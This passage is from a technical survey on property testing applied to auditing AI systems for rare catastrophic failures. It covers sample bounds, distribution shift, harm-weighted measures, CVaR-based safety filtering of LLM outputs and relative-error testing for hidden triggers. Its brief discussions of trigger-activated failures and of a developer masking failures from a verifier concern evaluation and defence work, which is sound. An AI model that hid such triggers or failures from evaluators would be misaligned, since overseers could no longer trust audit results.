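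The table gives orders of growth for n-bit inputs, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. A halfspace outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the input bits reaches a threshold. The entries in the last three rows of the right-hand column are for a fixed ε, as is the entry for monotone functions under the uniform distribution.

| Property | Uniform distribution | Unknown distribution |
|---|---|---|
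| Never fails | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Linear | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Depends on at most k bits | at most k/ε | k/ε |
| Conjunction | 1/ε | n^(1/3) |
| Halfspace | a power of 1/ε | n |
| Monotone | √n | 2^Ω(n) |

Chen and colleagues propose a compromise between the two columns. Their distribution-robust tester is designed for a particular distribution, such as the uniform one, and may answer "abstain" if the samples come from another. Whatever D is, the tester must have only a small probability of accepting or rejecting wrongly, and it must not abstain when D is the expected distribution. One method is to run a suitable test several times on samples from each distribution and abstain if the acceptance rates differ. This brings the number of samples and queries needed for conjunctions back down to about 1/ε. For monotonicity, a tester that fixes its queries in advance still needs at least 2^Ω(n^(1/4)), because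 violations can be concentrated in a few regions that are common under D but that uniform queries almost never reach. The definition also lets a tester abstain whenever D differs from the expected distribution, so an evaluator whose real requests look nothing like uniform inputs may get no verdict.

### Checking a system without learning it

An auditor may have only a record of past inputs and the system's answers, with no way to choose inputs. One way to test for a property from such a record is to find a function that has the property and fits the record, then check on fresh samples that it agrees with the system. This amounts to learning the system's function, and testing would be more attractive if it needed much less data than learning does.

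For a fixed ε, the number of samples needed to learn a class of functions is proportional to its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Blais and colleagues asked when testing from samples requires nearly as many. They defined the lower VC dimension, or LVC dimension, as the largest k such that the class can label *every* set of k inputs in all possible ways, whereas the VC dimension requires only one such set. If both dimensions equal d when measured within some set S of inputs, and S contains at least 5d inputs, testing takes at least about d/log d samples.

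The proof uses a tester to estimate how many different inputs D can produce. Suppose D is spread over t inputs from S, and those inputs are labeled at random. If t is at most the LVC dimension, some function in the class fits all the labels, so the tester must accept. If t is several times the VC dimension, random labels almost certainly disagree with every function in the class on a sizeable share of the inputs, so the tester must reject. The tester can therefore distinguish a D with few possible inputs from one with many, and earlier work on estimating the number of possible outcomes had shown that this takes about t/log t samples.

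For halfspaces over n real-valued inputs, both dimensions equal n + 1 on points in general position, so testing takes at least about n/log n samples, while learning takes about n. If a lender says that its model approves applicants by a linear score, an auditor who has only past decisions needs nearly as many of them to check this claim as to reconstruct the score. Letting the auditor choose which inputs to query hardly helps, since Chen and colleagues report that distribution-free testing of halfspaces also takes almost n queries. Blais and colleagues prove similar sample bounds for decision trees and for functions that output 1 on a union of k intervals.

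Other properties are much easier to test than to learn. In an example that Blais and colleagues take from Goldreich and colleagues, f must output 1 whenever the first input bit is 1 and can output anything on the other half of the inputs. This freedom makes the property's VC dimension at least 2^(n−1), so learning such a function is infeasible for large n. Testing the property takes about 1/ε samples, since the tester just looks for an input that starts with 1 and has output 0.

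The property "never produces a catastrophic output" has the same form. It restricts each answer separately and does not otherwise constrain the system, so an auditor can bound the failure rate by judging about 3/ε answers, without being able to predict the system's behavior in other respects. Learning a copy of the system would not solve the problem of rare failures either, because a copy that agrees with the system on all but a fraction ε of D may disagree with it on exactly the inputs that cause catastrophes.

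Between these extremes, birthday arguments roughly halve the exponent in the number of samples. Blais and colleagues use roughly 2^(k/2) samples, ignoring smaller factors, to test whether a function depends on at most k bits, while learning such a function takes at least about 2^k. For monotone functions of n bits, testing takes about 2^(n/2) samples and learning takes nearly 2^n.

### Help from an untrusted prover

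The developer of a system usually knows far more about it than the evaluator, but has an interest in the result. *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (Aaronson, Gur and colleagues, 2023) studies how a tester can use help from such a party without trusting it. The verifier can query f and draw samples from D as before, and can also exchange messages with a prover who knows all of f but does not see the verifier's queries or samples. If f has the property, an honest prover must be able to convince the verifier. If f is ε-far from the property under D, any prover, however much computing power it has, may convince the verifier with only small probability.

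Their general protocol works roughly as follows. Think of f as a table of N outputs.

1. The verifier and prover reduce the claim that the table has the property to a set of algebraic conditions at random points. A table with the property satisfies them, and with high probability at most one table close to f in Hamming distance does.
2. The verifier draws about 1/ε samples from D and adds the outputs it sees to the conditions.
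3. An existing protocol for the uniform distribution checks whether f is close to any table that satisfies all the conditions.

If f is ε-far from the property under D, a cheating prover could try to pass off a nearby table that satisfies the first set of conditions. But that table must disagree with f on a fraction ε of D, so the samples in the second step probably include a disagreement and rule it out. The protocol in the third step then detects that f is far from every remaining table.

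This works for every property that a shallow circuit can decide from the whole table, including some for which a tester without a prover must read almost all N outputs. For ε of at least 1/√N, the verifier needs about √N samples and queries, and exchanges about √N bits with the prover. √N is only a thousand when N is a million, but it is about 10^15 for 100-bit inputs. The honest prover also has to process the full table.

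Some properties allow much larger savings. If a property depends only on how many inputs have output 1, the verifier needs about 1/ε samples and log²N/ε bits of communication, while a tester without a prover can need nearly N^(1/3) samples and queries. Aaronson and colleagues do not settle whether a prover can beat the known limits for monotonicity, conjunctions and juntas. For functions that output 1 on a union of separate rectangles in a fixed number of dimensions, *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) gives a protocol whose verifier needs fewer samples than learning would.

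A prover cannot reduce the number of samples and queries the verifier needs to check "never fails" below about 1/ε. A developer whose system has failures can send exactly the messages that an honest developer would send about a system that never fails. The verifier can detect the difference only if one of its own samples or queries lands in the failure set, so the 1/p argument for evaluators who work alone applies here too. Aaronson and colleagues note that the same limit applies to every nondegenerate property, even under the uniform distribution.

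### When the inputs change after the test

A distribution-free tester works whatever D is, provided that its samples come from D, but its verdict applies only to that D. A system that passes on this year's requests has a low failure rate on them, but the result gives no such assurance about next year's.

How much worse can the failure rate get? Suppose that the distribution changes from D to D′, and that no input becomes more than R times likelier, so D′(x) ≤ R × D(x) for every x. If F is the failure set and p is the failure rate under D, then the new failure rate is

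p′ = Σ D′(x) ≤ Σ R × D(x) = R × p, with both sums over the inputs x in F.

The failure rate rises by at most a factor of R. It reaches this bound if every failing input becomes R times as likely, so we can't tighten the bound without knowing more about F. The bound also holds for systems that fail randomly, with each input's term multiplied by the probability of failure on that input.

For example, suppose a document-processing system fails on files in an obsolete format, and one request in a million contains such a file. To exclude failure rates above one in 100,000, an evaluator tests the system on 300,000 real requests. The system meets this requirement, and it has about a 74% chance of passing the test. Then a customer with a large archive of old files signs up, and one request in a hundred now contains the format. R is 10,000, and at a million requests a day, the system now fails 10,000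 times a day instead of once.

The test result was correct, but after the change it guarantees only that the failure rate is below 10%, which is 10,000 times one in 100,000. To guarantee a rate below one in 100,000 after a shift of this size, the evaluator would have had to rule out rates above one in a billion beforehand, which takes 3 billion samples without a failure. Retesting after the change takes far fewer samples, since 300 new requests will reveal the failure with 95% probability. But the evaluator has to know when to retest. Because 99% of requests look the same as before, an evaluator who makes only a general comparison of old and new traffic could easily dismiss the change as minor.

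The evaluator rarely knows R. An input missing from 300,000 samples may have a probability of one in a million or of zero. If its probability was zero and it later appears, no finite R applies. This can happen when a product gains a feature or becomes available in another language, or when an attacker finds a failing input and sends it repeatedly.

The bound also shows when uniform testing is good enough. If no input is more than R times likelier in real use than under the uniform distribution, a uniform test that excludes failure rates above ε/R also excludes rates above ε in real use. In the 20-bit trigger example, R must be at least 10,486, because the failure rate is 2^−20 under uniform inputs and 1% in real use. The evaluator would need about 3.1 million uniform queries to have the same chance of finding the failure as with 300 real requests.

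A guarantee that the failure rate stays below 100% under every possible distribution would survive any later change of distribution, but it requires that the system have no failing inputs. If the system fails on even one input, its failure rate is 100% under the distribution that consists of that input alone. (For a system that fails by chance, a rate of at most ε under every distribution means a chance of at most ε on every input.) The R-fold bound leads to the same conclusion. Starting from a uniform distribution over N inputs, no change can make an input more than N times likelier, so R = N covers every case. Keeping N × p below 1 requires a failure rate p below 1/N, but one failing input already makes p equal to 1/N, so the failure set must be empty.

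## Weighting failures by the harm they do

The failure rate gives every failure the same weight, however much harm it does. Suppose a system pays invoices of equal value, and let the loss ℓ(x) be the share of the money lost on invoice x, from 0 for a correct payment to 1 for a payment sent to a stranger. System A sends one payment in a million to a stranger and makes no other mistakes. System B overpays one invoice in a thousand by 1%. B fails a thousand times as often as A, but none of its failures is serious.

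The obvious correction is to measure expected harm, the average of ℓ(x) over all payments. B is still ten times worse than A by this measure, which is correct if only the total amount lost matters. But a large loss may do damage beyond its amount, such as bankrupting somebody. An evaluator can include that damage in ℓ, but this doesn't reduce the number of queries the test needs. If the worst possible loss is $1 million, ruling out an expected harm above $1 per payment means detecting a system that loses $1 million on one payment in a million, which takes about 3 million clean queries.

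The alternative is a measure that gives large losses more than proportional weight. An L_q distance averages the q-th powers of the losses and takes the q-th root. Conditional value at risk averages the losses over only the worst fraction α of cases. The maximum is the loss in the worst case alone.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Expected harm (L_1) | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
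| L_2 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| L_4 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Average over the worst 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Average over the worst 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.01 |

A becomes the worse system once q is large enough or α is small enough. Its numbers also become much larger, so its failure might seem easier to detect.

### L_q distances

For functions with values between 0 and 1, the L_q distance is

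d_q(f, g) = (average of |f(x) − g(x)|^q)^(1/q), with q ≥ 1.

The literature calls the exponent p, but p here stands for the failure rate. *L_p-testing* (Berman, Raskhodnikova and Yaroslavtsev, 2014) began the systematic study of testers that use this distance instead of the Hamming distance. The paper was motivated by noisy data. If every measurement is slightly off, the Hamming distance from the correct data is 100%, but the L_1 distance is small.

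One of their problems is to test whether a list of n numbers between 0 and 1 is in increasing order. In lecture notes for her course *Sublinear Algorithms*, Raskhodnikova (2025) gives the number of queries as about (log n)/ε under Hamming distance and about 1/ε^q under L_q distance, however long the list is. For q = 1, the tester looks at random positions and rejects if it sees two numbers out of order. It works for the following reasons:

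1. For any threshold t, replace each number by 1 if it is at least t and by 0 otherwise. The list's L_1 distance from sorted equals the average, over all t between 0 and 1, of the Hamming distances of these 0/1 lists from sorted. If the L_1 distance is at least ε, some threshold therefore gives a 0/1 list that is ε-far from sorted.
2. In that 0/1 list, the first εn/2 ones all come before the last εn/2 zeros. Otherwise, one could sort the list by changing fewer than εn entries.
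3. A sample of 4/ε random positions includes at least one of those ones and one of those zeros with probability at least 72%. The corresponding numbers in the original list are out of order, and the tester can see this without knowing t.

With ε = 1%, 400 queries are enough for a list of any length, because small errors add little to the L_1 distance. If we take the list 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 and swap the first entry with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, we have to change half the entries to make it sorted again, but each only by 1/n.

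Rare catastrophic failures offer no such saving. With the judge's yes/no labels, every difference is 0 or 1, and raising it to the power q changes nothing. The average of the q-th powers is the failure rate p, so the distance from "never fails" is

d_q = p^(1/q).

For a failure rate p of one in a million, the L_q distance p^(1/q) is 0.001 when q = 2, 0.1 when q = 6, and 0.5 when q = 20. The failure set is the same in all three cases, and each random query hits it with probability p, so raising q makes the distance larger without making the failures easier to find. A tester that must reject at L_q distance ε has to detect failure rates as low as ε^q, which takes about 3/ε^q queries. For ε = 0.1 and q = 6, this is 3 million, the same as the 3/p rule gives.

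An evaluator who keeps ε at 1% needs 300 queries when q is 1, 30,000 when q is 2, and 3 million when q is 3. The test needs more queries because raising q makes it stricter. According to Raskhodnikova, the same holds for every property of yes/no functions, since testing at L_q distance ε takes exactly as many queries as testing at Hamming distance ε^q. For functions with values between 0 and 1, L_q testing at ε takes at least as many queries as L_1 testing at ε and at most as many as L_1 testing at ε^q.

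### The average over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk comes from finance, where it measures the average loss on the worst days. It improves on reporting a percentile of the losses, which doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are. The 99th percentile of System A's losses is 0, and would still be 0 if its failures were a thousand times as harmful.

For yes/no losses, conditional value at risk is easy to calculate. If p is at least α, the worst fraction α of cases consists entirely of failures, and the average loss is 1. If p is smaller, the worst fraction contains all the failures and is filled up with clean cases, so the average is p/α. Therefore

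CVaR_α = min(1, p/α).

*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) gives a general formula, the smallest value over all t of t + (average of max(ℓ(x) − t, 0))/α. For yes/no losses, the minimum occurs at t = 0 or t = 1, which gives the same result. The formula also handles ties at the boundary of the worst fraction correctly, which matters here because nearly all the losses are exactly 0. Averaging only the losses above the boundary would give 1 for every failure rate between 0 and α.

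With a failure rate of one in a million and α = 1%, the conditional value at risk is only 0.0001. It reaches 1/2 only if α is at most two in a million. But a random query falls in the worst fraction α of cases with probability α, so the evaluator needs about 1/α queries to expect one such case and about 3/α to have a 95% chance of one. More generally, ruling out a conditional value at risk of η takes about 3/(ηα) queries with no failures, because the failure rate could be as low as ηα.

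### Controlling the tail losses of a language model

Recent methods use conditional value at risk to set safety filters. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, consider a language model that generates several candidate answers to each prompt. An automatic scorer rates how harmful each answer is, and a filter discards answers that score above a cutoff. If no answer survives, the model declines to respond, which counts as zero loss. The method chooses the cutoff from a sample of prompts for which people have also rated the answers:

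1. For each prompt and each possible cutoff, take the worst human rating among the answers that survive. This loss can only grow as the cutoff rises.
2. For each cutoff, average the losses over the worst fraction α of prompts and add a margin for sampling error, which is 1.645 standard errors for 95% confidence.
3. Start from the strictest cutoff and raise it for as long as the result stays at or below the target.

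In the limit of many rated prompts, the true average over the worst cases meets the target with probability at least 95%. The guarantee doesn't require the automatic scorer to agree with people. A poor scorer only makes the filter discard more answers than necessary.

In the experiment, Chen, Shen and colleagues generated 40 answers to each of 10,000 prompts with LLaMA 2 7B and kept at most 32 per prompt after checks for quality and variety. They chose cutoffs on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, with α set to 50%, 25% and 10% and targets from 0.15 to 0.35 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. The method met its targets on the held-out prompts. Two more conservative methods, whose guarantees hold for any sample size, also met them but discarded more answers. The "human" ratings came from Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, and the automatic scores came from a version of it that the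 researchers had deliberately trained on biased data, so the experiment didn't test agreement with real people.

These targets are far too loose to exclude rare catastrophes. If all other losses are zero, a target average loss of 0.15 over the worst 10% of prompts allows the worst possible loss on 1.5% of all prompts, and a target of 0.35 over the worst 50% allows it on 17.5%.

Choosing a much smaller α would break the method unless the sample also grew. Suppose α is one in 10,000, the target is 0.15, and the filtered model fails with loss 1 on one prompt in 50,000 and has zero loss on all others. The true average over the worst cases is 0.2, so the model should not pass. But a sample of 6,000 prompts has an 89% chance of including no failures, in which case the estimate and its margin are both zero and the model passes. The theorem behind the method excludes this case by assuming that losses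 vary continuously, and its guarantee is for large samples. A method valid for any sample size would have to allow for failure rates of up to about 3 in 6,000, so it would not certify this target.

The guarantee also applies only to prompts from the same distribution as the sample. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by adjusting the cutoff after every answer. For any sequence of prompts, even one chosen by an adversary, the average loss over the worst fraction α of the first T rounds exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T. For losses between 0 and 1, the paper's bounds give a constant of about 15 when α = 15% and 2,600 when α = 1%. Bringing the excess below 0.1 could therefore take over 20,000 rounds when α = 15% and over 600 million when α = 1%.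 In a test on Llama 3.2-3B with α = 15% and a target of 0.1, the method stayed close to the target even as the sampling shifted towards more toxic answers. However, it adjusts only after losses have happened, which is acceptable for offensive remarks but not for a failure that must never occur.

### The maximum

As q grows, or as α shrinks to zero, both measures approach the maximum loss. For yes/no failures, the maximum is 1 if the system fails on any input and 0 otherwise. Testing with the maximum as the distance therefore means deciding whether the system ever fails, which takes nearly as many queries as there are inputs. A system that fails on one input out of 2^100 has an L_100 distance of 1/2 and a maximum distance of 1.

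Grave failures are easier to find if the loss changes gradually with the input, because milder failures must then surround them. Suppose a controller receives n sensor readings, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and changing every reading by up to 0.1 changes the loss by at most 0.5. If the loss is 1 at some point away from the edges, it is at least 0.5 throughout a cube of side 0.2 centered on that point. With two sensors, the cube fills 4% of the input space, and 75 random queries have a 95% chance of hitting it. With 20 sensors, it fills about one part in 10^14, and the evaluator needs about 3 × 10^14 queries for the same chance.

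Ferreira Pinto (2023), in *Directed Poincaré Inequalities and L^1 Monotonicity Testing of Lipschitz Functions*, uses similar geometry to prove a lower bound on the number of queries needed to test monotonicity under the averaged L_1 distance. If a function of n readings can change at a rate of at most L, a ball of radius r has room for a violation of monotonicity about Lr deep, which contributes about L × r^(n+1) to the distance. Setting this contribution equal to ε gives the size of the smallest ball that can contain all the violations of a function ε-far from monotone. For fixed n, a tester needs at least about (L/ε)^(n/(n+1)) queries to find that ball. This bound is √(L/ε) for one reading and approaches L/ε as the number of readings grows, so the benefit of smoothness fades. A language model's input is text, where changing one word can activate a trigger, so an evaluator can't assume even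 this much smoothness.

### When the stakes are known in advance

Harm does reduce the number of queries if the evaluator knows how much is at stake before running the system. Let w(x) be the stake of input x, meaning the most harm that a failure on x could do. The harm-weighted failure rate is the share of the total stake that lies on failing inputs:

h = (sum of w(x) over failing inputs) / (sum of w(x) over all inputs).

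If the evaluator picks each input with probability proportional to its stake, the chance of finding a failure on each query equals the harm-weighted failure rate, h. About 3/h queries without a failure then rule out a harm-weighted rate of h or more with 95% confidence.

Suppose a company makes a million payments, of which 100 are for $1 million each and the rest are for $100 each. The large payments make up half the total value of about $200 million. If the system misdirects all the large payments and no others, its failure rate is one in 10,000, and a uniform random sample of 300 payments has only a 3% chance of including a failure. If the evaluator instead samples in proportion to value, each draw has a 50% chance of finding a failure, and five draws have a 97% chance of finding at least one.

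If the system misdirects one of the large payments, p is one in a million but h is 0.5%. Sampling by value takes about 600 draws for a 95% chance of finding the failure, while uniform sampling without repeats takes 950,000. The ratio h/p equals the average stake of the failing inputs divided by the average stake of all inputs, which here is $1 million divided by $200, or 5,000. If every input has the same stake, the ratio is 1 and sampling by value has no advantage. The 1/p lower bound still applies to an evaluator who wants to exclude all failures, including those on $100 payments.

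Financial auditors call this method monetary-unit sampling. They treat every dollar as a separate item, draw dollars at random, and check the transactions those dollars belong to. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes sampling in proportion to reported value as common in financial auditing. It applies the same idea to elections by sampling batches of ballots according to how large an error each could contain.

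*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares sampling by value with other ways of estimating what fraction of a company's reported money is misstated. An auditor who needs certainty should check transactions from the largest down, and stop when the unchecked remainder is small enough to ignore. In the payments example, being certain that less than 1% of the value is misdirected would mean checking about 980,000 payments. Sampling by value gives 95% confidence after about 300 draws without a failure. Some of those draws would repeat large payments, which come up often. The paper's method avoids repeats by removing each transaction once the auditor has checked it.

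In simulations by Shekhar and colleagues, large transactions were on average between 10 and 1,000 times the size of small ones. Sampling by value narrowed the estimate faster than uniform sampling, whether the large or the small transactions had the bigger percentage errors. The advantage was greatest when a few transactions held most of the money. Shekhar and colleagues also prove that, by their criterion, the ideal sampling probability is proportional to value times error. Auditors can't apply this rule exactly because they don't know the errors before they sample.

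Sampling by stakes can underestimate harm when the evaluator misjudges the stakes. If no input's true share of the total stake is more than K times its assumed share, the true harm-weighted rate is at most K times the measured one, by the same argument as for a change in the distribution of inputs. But K is infinite if the evaluator assigns no stake to an input that has one. For example, a request to update a supplier's bank details involves no payment, so an evaluator who uses the payment amount as the stake would never test it. If the system accepts a forged request, all later payments to that supplier go to the forger. For a chatbot, it may be impossible to judge the stakes beforehand, because a harmless question can receive a dangerous answer.

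Sampling by value can also miss failures among inputs whose stakes really are low. If the system misdirects one in a thousand of the $100 payments, p is 0.1% but h is only 0.05%, because half the draws go to the large payments. Sampling by value then takes about 6,000 draws instead of 3,000. The difference is greater for a failure triggered by a particular phrase that appears on a single $100 invoice, where sampling by value takes 6 million draws. The failure hardly matters while only $100 is at risk, but the same phrase may appear next month on an invoice for $1 million.

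An evaluator can guard against this by drawing half of the test inputs uniformly and half in proportion to stakes. The combined test needs at most twice as many queries as the better of the two methods alone. It also has some chance of selecting any payment, even one with an assumed stake of zero.

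## Measuring distance relative to the size of the failure set

Most of the measures so far compare a system's failures with all its inputs, whether they count the inputs equally or weight them by frequency or by harm. Another approach measures error relative to the size of the failure set. Suppose a system fails on one input in a million, and a proposed description of its failures misses half of them. The description is wrong on only one input in two million, so it is almost perfect by Hamming distance, even though its error is half the size of the failure set. Researchers in property testing first met this problem with graphs, and dealt with it by changing the denominator of the distance measure.

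A graph consists of vertices and edges that join some pairs of them. In the dense-graph model of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, a tester can check whether an edge joins a given pair. *Quantum property testing in sparse directed graphs* (2024) defines a graph with V vertices as ε-far from a property in this model if one has to add or remove at least εV² edges to obtain the property. A social network with a million users who have 100 friends each contains 50 million edges. At ε = 1%, εV² is 10 billion, or 200 times the number of edges in the network, so even deleting every friendship would change far fewer than εV² edges. As *Fast Distributed Algorithms for Testing Graph Properties* (2016) points out, this model can't distinguish any graph from an empty one if its number of edges grows more slowly than V².

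Later models use smaller denominators. Goldreich and Ron's bounded-degree model, for graphs in which no vertex has more than d edges, divides the number of changes by dV. With d = 100, 1% means a million edges in the social network. The general graph model, which Goldreich covers in a textbook chapter, divides by the actual number of edges, so 1% means 500,000. Testers for sparse graphs also need a different kind of query. In the network, only one pair of vertices in 10,000 is joined by an edge, so checking random pairs nearly always finds no edge. Asking for a vertex's neighbours finds edges directly.

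### Relative distance and the sample source

Chen and colleagues made both changes for yes/no functions in their 2024 paper on monotonicity. Call an input on which f outputs 1 a yes-input, and let Y be the number of yes-inputs. (The papers write N for this number, but N here is the number of all inputs.) The relative distance from f to g is

rel(f, g) = (number of inputs x with f(x) ≠ g(x)) / Y.

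The relative distance is the Hamming distance divided by p, where p = Y/N is the tested function's share of yes-inputs. If f outputs 1 when 20 particular bits are all 1, and g requires a 21st bit as well, they disagree on half of f's yes-inputs. The relative distance from f to g is therefore 1/2, while the Hamming distance is about one in two million. The relative distance from g to f is 1, because g is now the tested function and has half as many yes-inputs. When the distances are small, those in the two directions differ by at most a constant factor.

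Besides making queries, the tester can call a sample source, which returns a uniformly random yes-input each time. If f has no yes-inputs, the source returns a special symbol, which proves that f is 0 everywhere. Queries and calls to the source both count towards the tester's complexity.

A construction by Chen and colleagues shows why queries alone are not enough. Suppose a filter reads 100 warning signs and should follow a monotone rule, blocking a request when at least 90 are present. A faulty version also blocks 2^47 randomly chosen combinations of exactly 50 signs, but lets through everything with 51 to 89. These faulty blocks make up 88% of the combinations it blocks, so the faulty version's relative distance from monotone is about 0.88. An evaluator who could only make queries would need about 700 trillion on average to find one faulty block, even if she knew to try combinations of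 exactly 50 signs. A single random draw from the blocked combinations has an 88% chance of being a faulty block, and one more query, with a sign added, then exposes the fault.

Samples alone are not enough either. A function that outputs 1 everywhere is monotone, and a function with random outputs is far from monotone, but samples of the yes-inputs look like random strings for both. A tester that can't make queries can't distinguish the two functions until strings begin to repeat, which takes about 2^(n/2) samples.

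An evaluator without a sample source can still run an ordinary tester with a threshold of about pε, because a relative distance of ε is a Hamming distance of pε. If the tester's query count is proportional to 1/ε, this multiplies it by about 1/p. The increase is small for properties whose functions all have many yes-inputs. For example, a linear function outputs 1 on half of all inputs unless it is 0 everywhere, so the linearity test works almost unchanged. For the function that outputs 1 only when 20 particular bits are all 1, the factor is about a million.

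### Testing monotonicity one step at a time

Now suppose the filter blocks a request only when 20 particular signs out of 100 are all present. It has Y = 2^80 yes-inputs, so log₂ Y = 80. By Hamming distance, this filter is nearly the same as the monotone filter that never blocks anything, so an ordinary tester could accept it whatever pattern the blocked requests formed.

The relative-error tester of Chen and colleagues, in the version that knows Y, works as follows:

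1. Draw a random yes-input x.
2. If x has more than 2 log₂ Y zeros, reject.
3. Otherwise, pick one of the zeros at random, change it to 1, and query f on the result. If the output is 0, reject.
4. Do this for 16 log₂ Y / ε yes-inputs, and accept if none of them led to a rejection.

The logarithm appears because if a monotone function has few yes-inputs, each of them must consist mostly of 1s. If x is a yes-input with z zeros, changing any subset of those zeros to 1s gives a yes-input. There are 2^z such subsets, so 2^z is at most Y and z is at most log₂ Y. A monotone function therefore always passes the second step, and it also always passes the third, so the tester has one-sided error.

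If f is ε-far from monotone in relative distance, making it monotone requires changing at least εY outputs. By an older theorem, f then has at least εY/2 violating steps, in which changing a single 0 to 1 turns a yes-input into a no-input. If no yes-input has more than log₂ Y zeros, there are at most Y log₂ Y upward steps from yes-inputs, and each round of the tester picks a violating one with probability at least ε/(2 log₂ Y). The number of rounds is the inverse of this probability, up to a constant factor. The larger constants in the algorithm cover functions in which some yes-inputs have more than log₂ Y zeros.

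For the filter with ε = 10%, the tester uses 12,800 samples and 12,800 queries, and it has at most a 13.5% chance of missing an ε-far function. Finding 12,800 yes-inputs by querying uniformly at random would take about 13 billion queries.

Particular faults can be much easier to find. Suppose a programming error makes the filter stop blocking whenever a 21st sign is also present. Every yes-input then has a 0 in that position, and the third step picks that zero with probability 1/40 on average. About 120 samples and 120 queries reveal the error with 95% probability. Without the sample source, collecting the 120 yes-inputs would take about 250 million queries.

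The evaluator usually doesn't know Y. Another version of the tester first draws some yes-inputs, takes the one with the most zeros, and uses that number of zeros in place of log₂ Y. It also queries a few random inputs obtained by changing some of that input's zeros to 1s, and rejects if any is a no-input. If the chosen yes-input has more than 2 log₂ Y zeros, more than Y² inputs lie above it, and only Y of them can be yes-inputs, so these queries almost certainly find a violation. For the 20-sign filter, a few hundred draws would typically include a yes-input with a little over 50 zeros, so the tester would need fewer rounds than if it knew that log₂ Y was 80.

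Little improvement on log Y is possible. *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^{1/2} queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that every tester needs at least about (log Y)^(1−c) samples and queries, for any constant c > 0. The original paper proved this only with exponent 2/3. Under Hamming distance, about √n queries are enough. Relative distance therefore makes monotonicity harder to test when log Y is close to n, but easier when log Y is well below √n.

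### Conjunctions, juntas and lists of triggers

Simpler rules need fewer samples and queries. A failure with a single trigger is a conjunction, and here the required bits may be 0s as well as 1s. Chen, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-error testing of conjunctions and decision lists*, test for conjunctions with about 1/ε samples and queries. In outline, their tester draws one yes-input y as a reference and makes two kinds of check:

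- It draws two more yes-inputs, x and x′, and queries x + x′ + y, adding bit by bit as in the linearity test. If f is a conjunction, all three inputs agree on the required bits, so the sum also has the required values and must be a yes-input.
- It takes a yes-input and resets some of the bits in which it differs from y to their values in y. This leaves the required bits unchanged, so the result must again be a yes-input.

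A function that outputs 1 when two particular bits are equal always passes the first check but can fail the second. The n^(1/3) complexity of testing for a conjunction under an unknown distribution doesn't arise here, because samples drawn uniformly from all the yes-inputs can't concentrate on a few difficult strings.

The same paper gives a tester for decision lists, which check single bits in a fixed order and give the output attached to the first condition that holds. A decision list with few yes-inputs must begin with a long run of conditions that lead to the output 0, and every yes-input has to avoid all of them. The tester therefore draws yes-inputs, fixes the bits that have the same value in all of them, and tests the function of the remaining bits, which should no longer have few yes-inputs. This idea also helps find triggers. With 15 random yes-inputs of the function that requires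 20 bits to be 1, the chance that any of the other 80 bits has the same value in all of them is only about 0.5%, so the samples reveal the whole trigger without any queries.

A junta that depends on at most k bits may output 1 on as few as one input in 2^k, so running an ordinary tester with a lower threshold takes about k × 2^k/ε queries. *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2025) gives a tester that needs only about k/ε samples and queries.

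A system may also have several triggers. An OR of s conjunctions, called a DNF formula with s terms, outputs 1 when at least one of the s triggers is present. Earlier results on learning gave a tester whose complexity was n raised to a power of about log(s/ε). In *DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error*, Chen, Pires and colleagues (2026) give a tester whose number of samples and queries depends only on s and ε. They drop a few unimportant terms and sort the rest into clusters. The terms in a cluster share one long conjunction and otherwise involve only a few bits, and a typical yes-input from one cluster differs in many places from the terms of all the others. The tester can therefore identify a yes-input's cluster and test each cluster separately.

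The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. The last row is based on *Halfspaces are hard to test with relative error* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2026), which also collects most of the other bounds.

| Property | Hamming distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Decision list | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Depends on at most k bits | k/ε | k/ε |
| DNF formula with s terms | s/ε | a power of s/ε |
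| Monotone | at most √n/ε² | at most (log Y)/ε |
| Halfspace | a power of 1/ε | at least log n, at most a power of n/ε |

### Why halfspaces are harder

For every property in the table except halfspaces, the complexity of testing under relative distance is at most a fixed power of the complexity under Hamming distance. A halfspace compares a weighted sum of the input bits with a threshold. The complexity of testing halfspaces must grow with n under relative distance but not under Hamming distance, so the gap can be arbitrarily large.

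The proof uses two kinds of functions built around a secret n-bit string z. The first kind outputs 1 on every input that differs from z in at most r places, where r is a small fraction of n. This is a halfspace, because the number of differences from z is a weighted sum of the input bits plus a constant. Nearly all of these inputs differ from z in exactly r places, so they lie on the surface of a ball around z. The second kind differs from the first only on that surface, which random cuts divide into patches. The function outputs 1 on some randomly chosen patches and 0 on the others. With reasonable probability, the resulting function is far from every halfspace.

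A few yes-inputs from either kind of function look like random points on the surface of a ball. To tell the two kinds apart, the tester has to query a surface point in a new patch, far from its samples, because queries inside the ball, outside it or close to a sample almost always get the same answer from both. Hitting the surface exactly, that far from the samples, requires a good estimate of the ball's center z, which a few samples can't provide. With 100 log n samples, a majority vote on each bit reveals z, and 100 queries on the surface are then enough to distinguish the functions. This construction therefore cannot prove a lower bound much higher than log n. Ordinary testers don't face this problem because the ball contains so few inputs that both functions are close to the all-0 function in Hamming distance.

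The lower bound matters little in practice, because with the constants in the theorem, the minimum number of samples for an input of a million bits is less than one. The upper bound is a bigger obstacle, since the best known tester for bit strings has to learn the halfspace first, which takes polynomially many samples in n.

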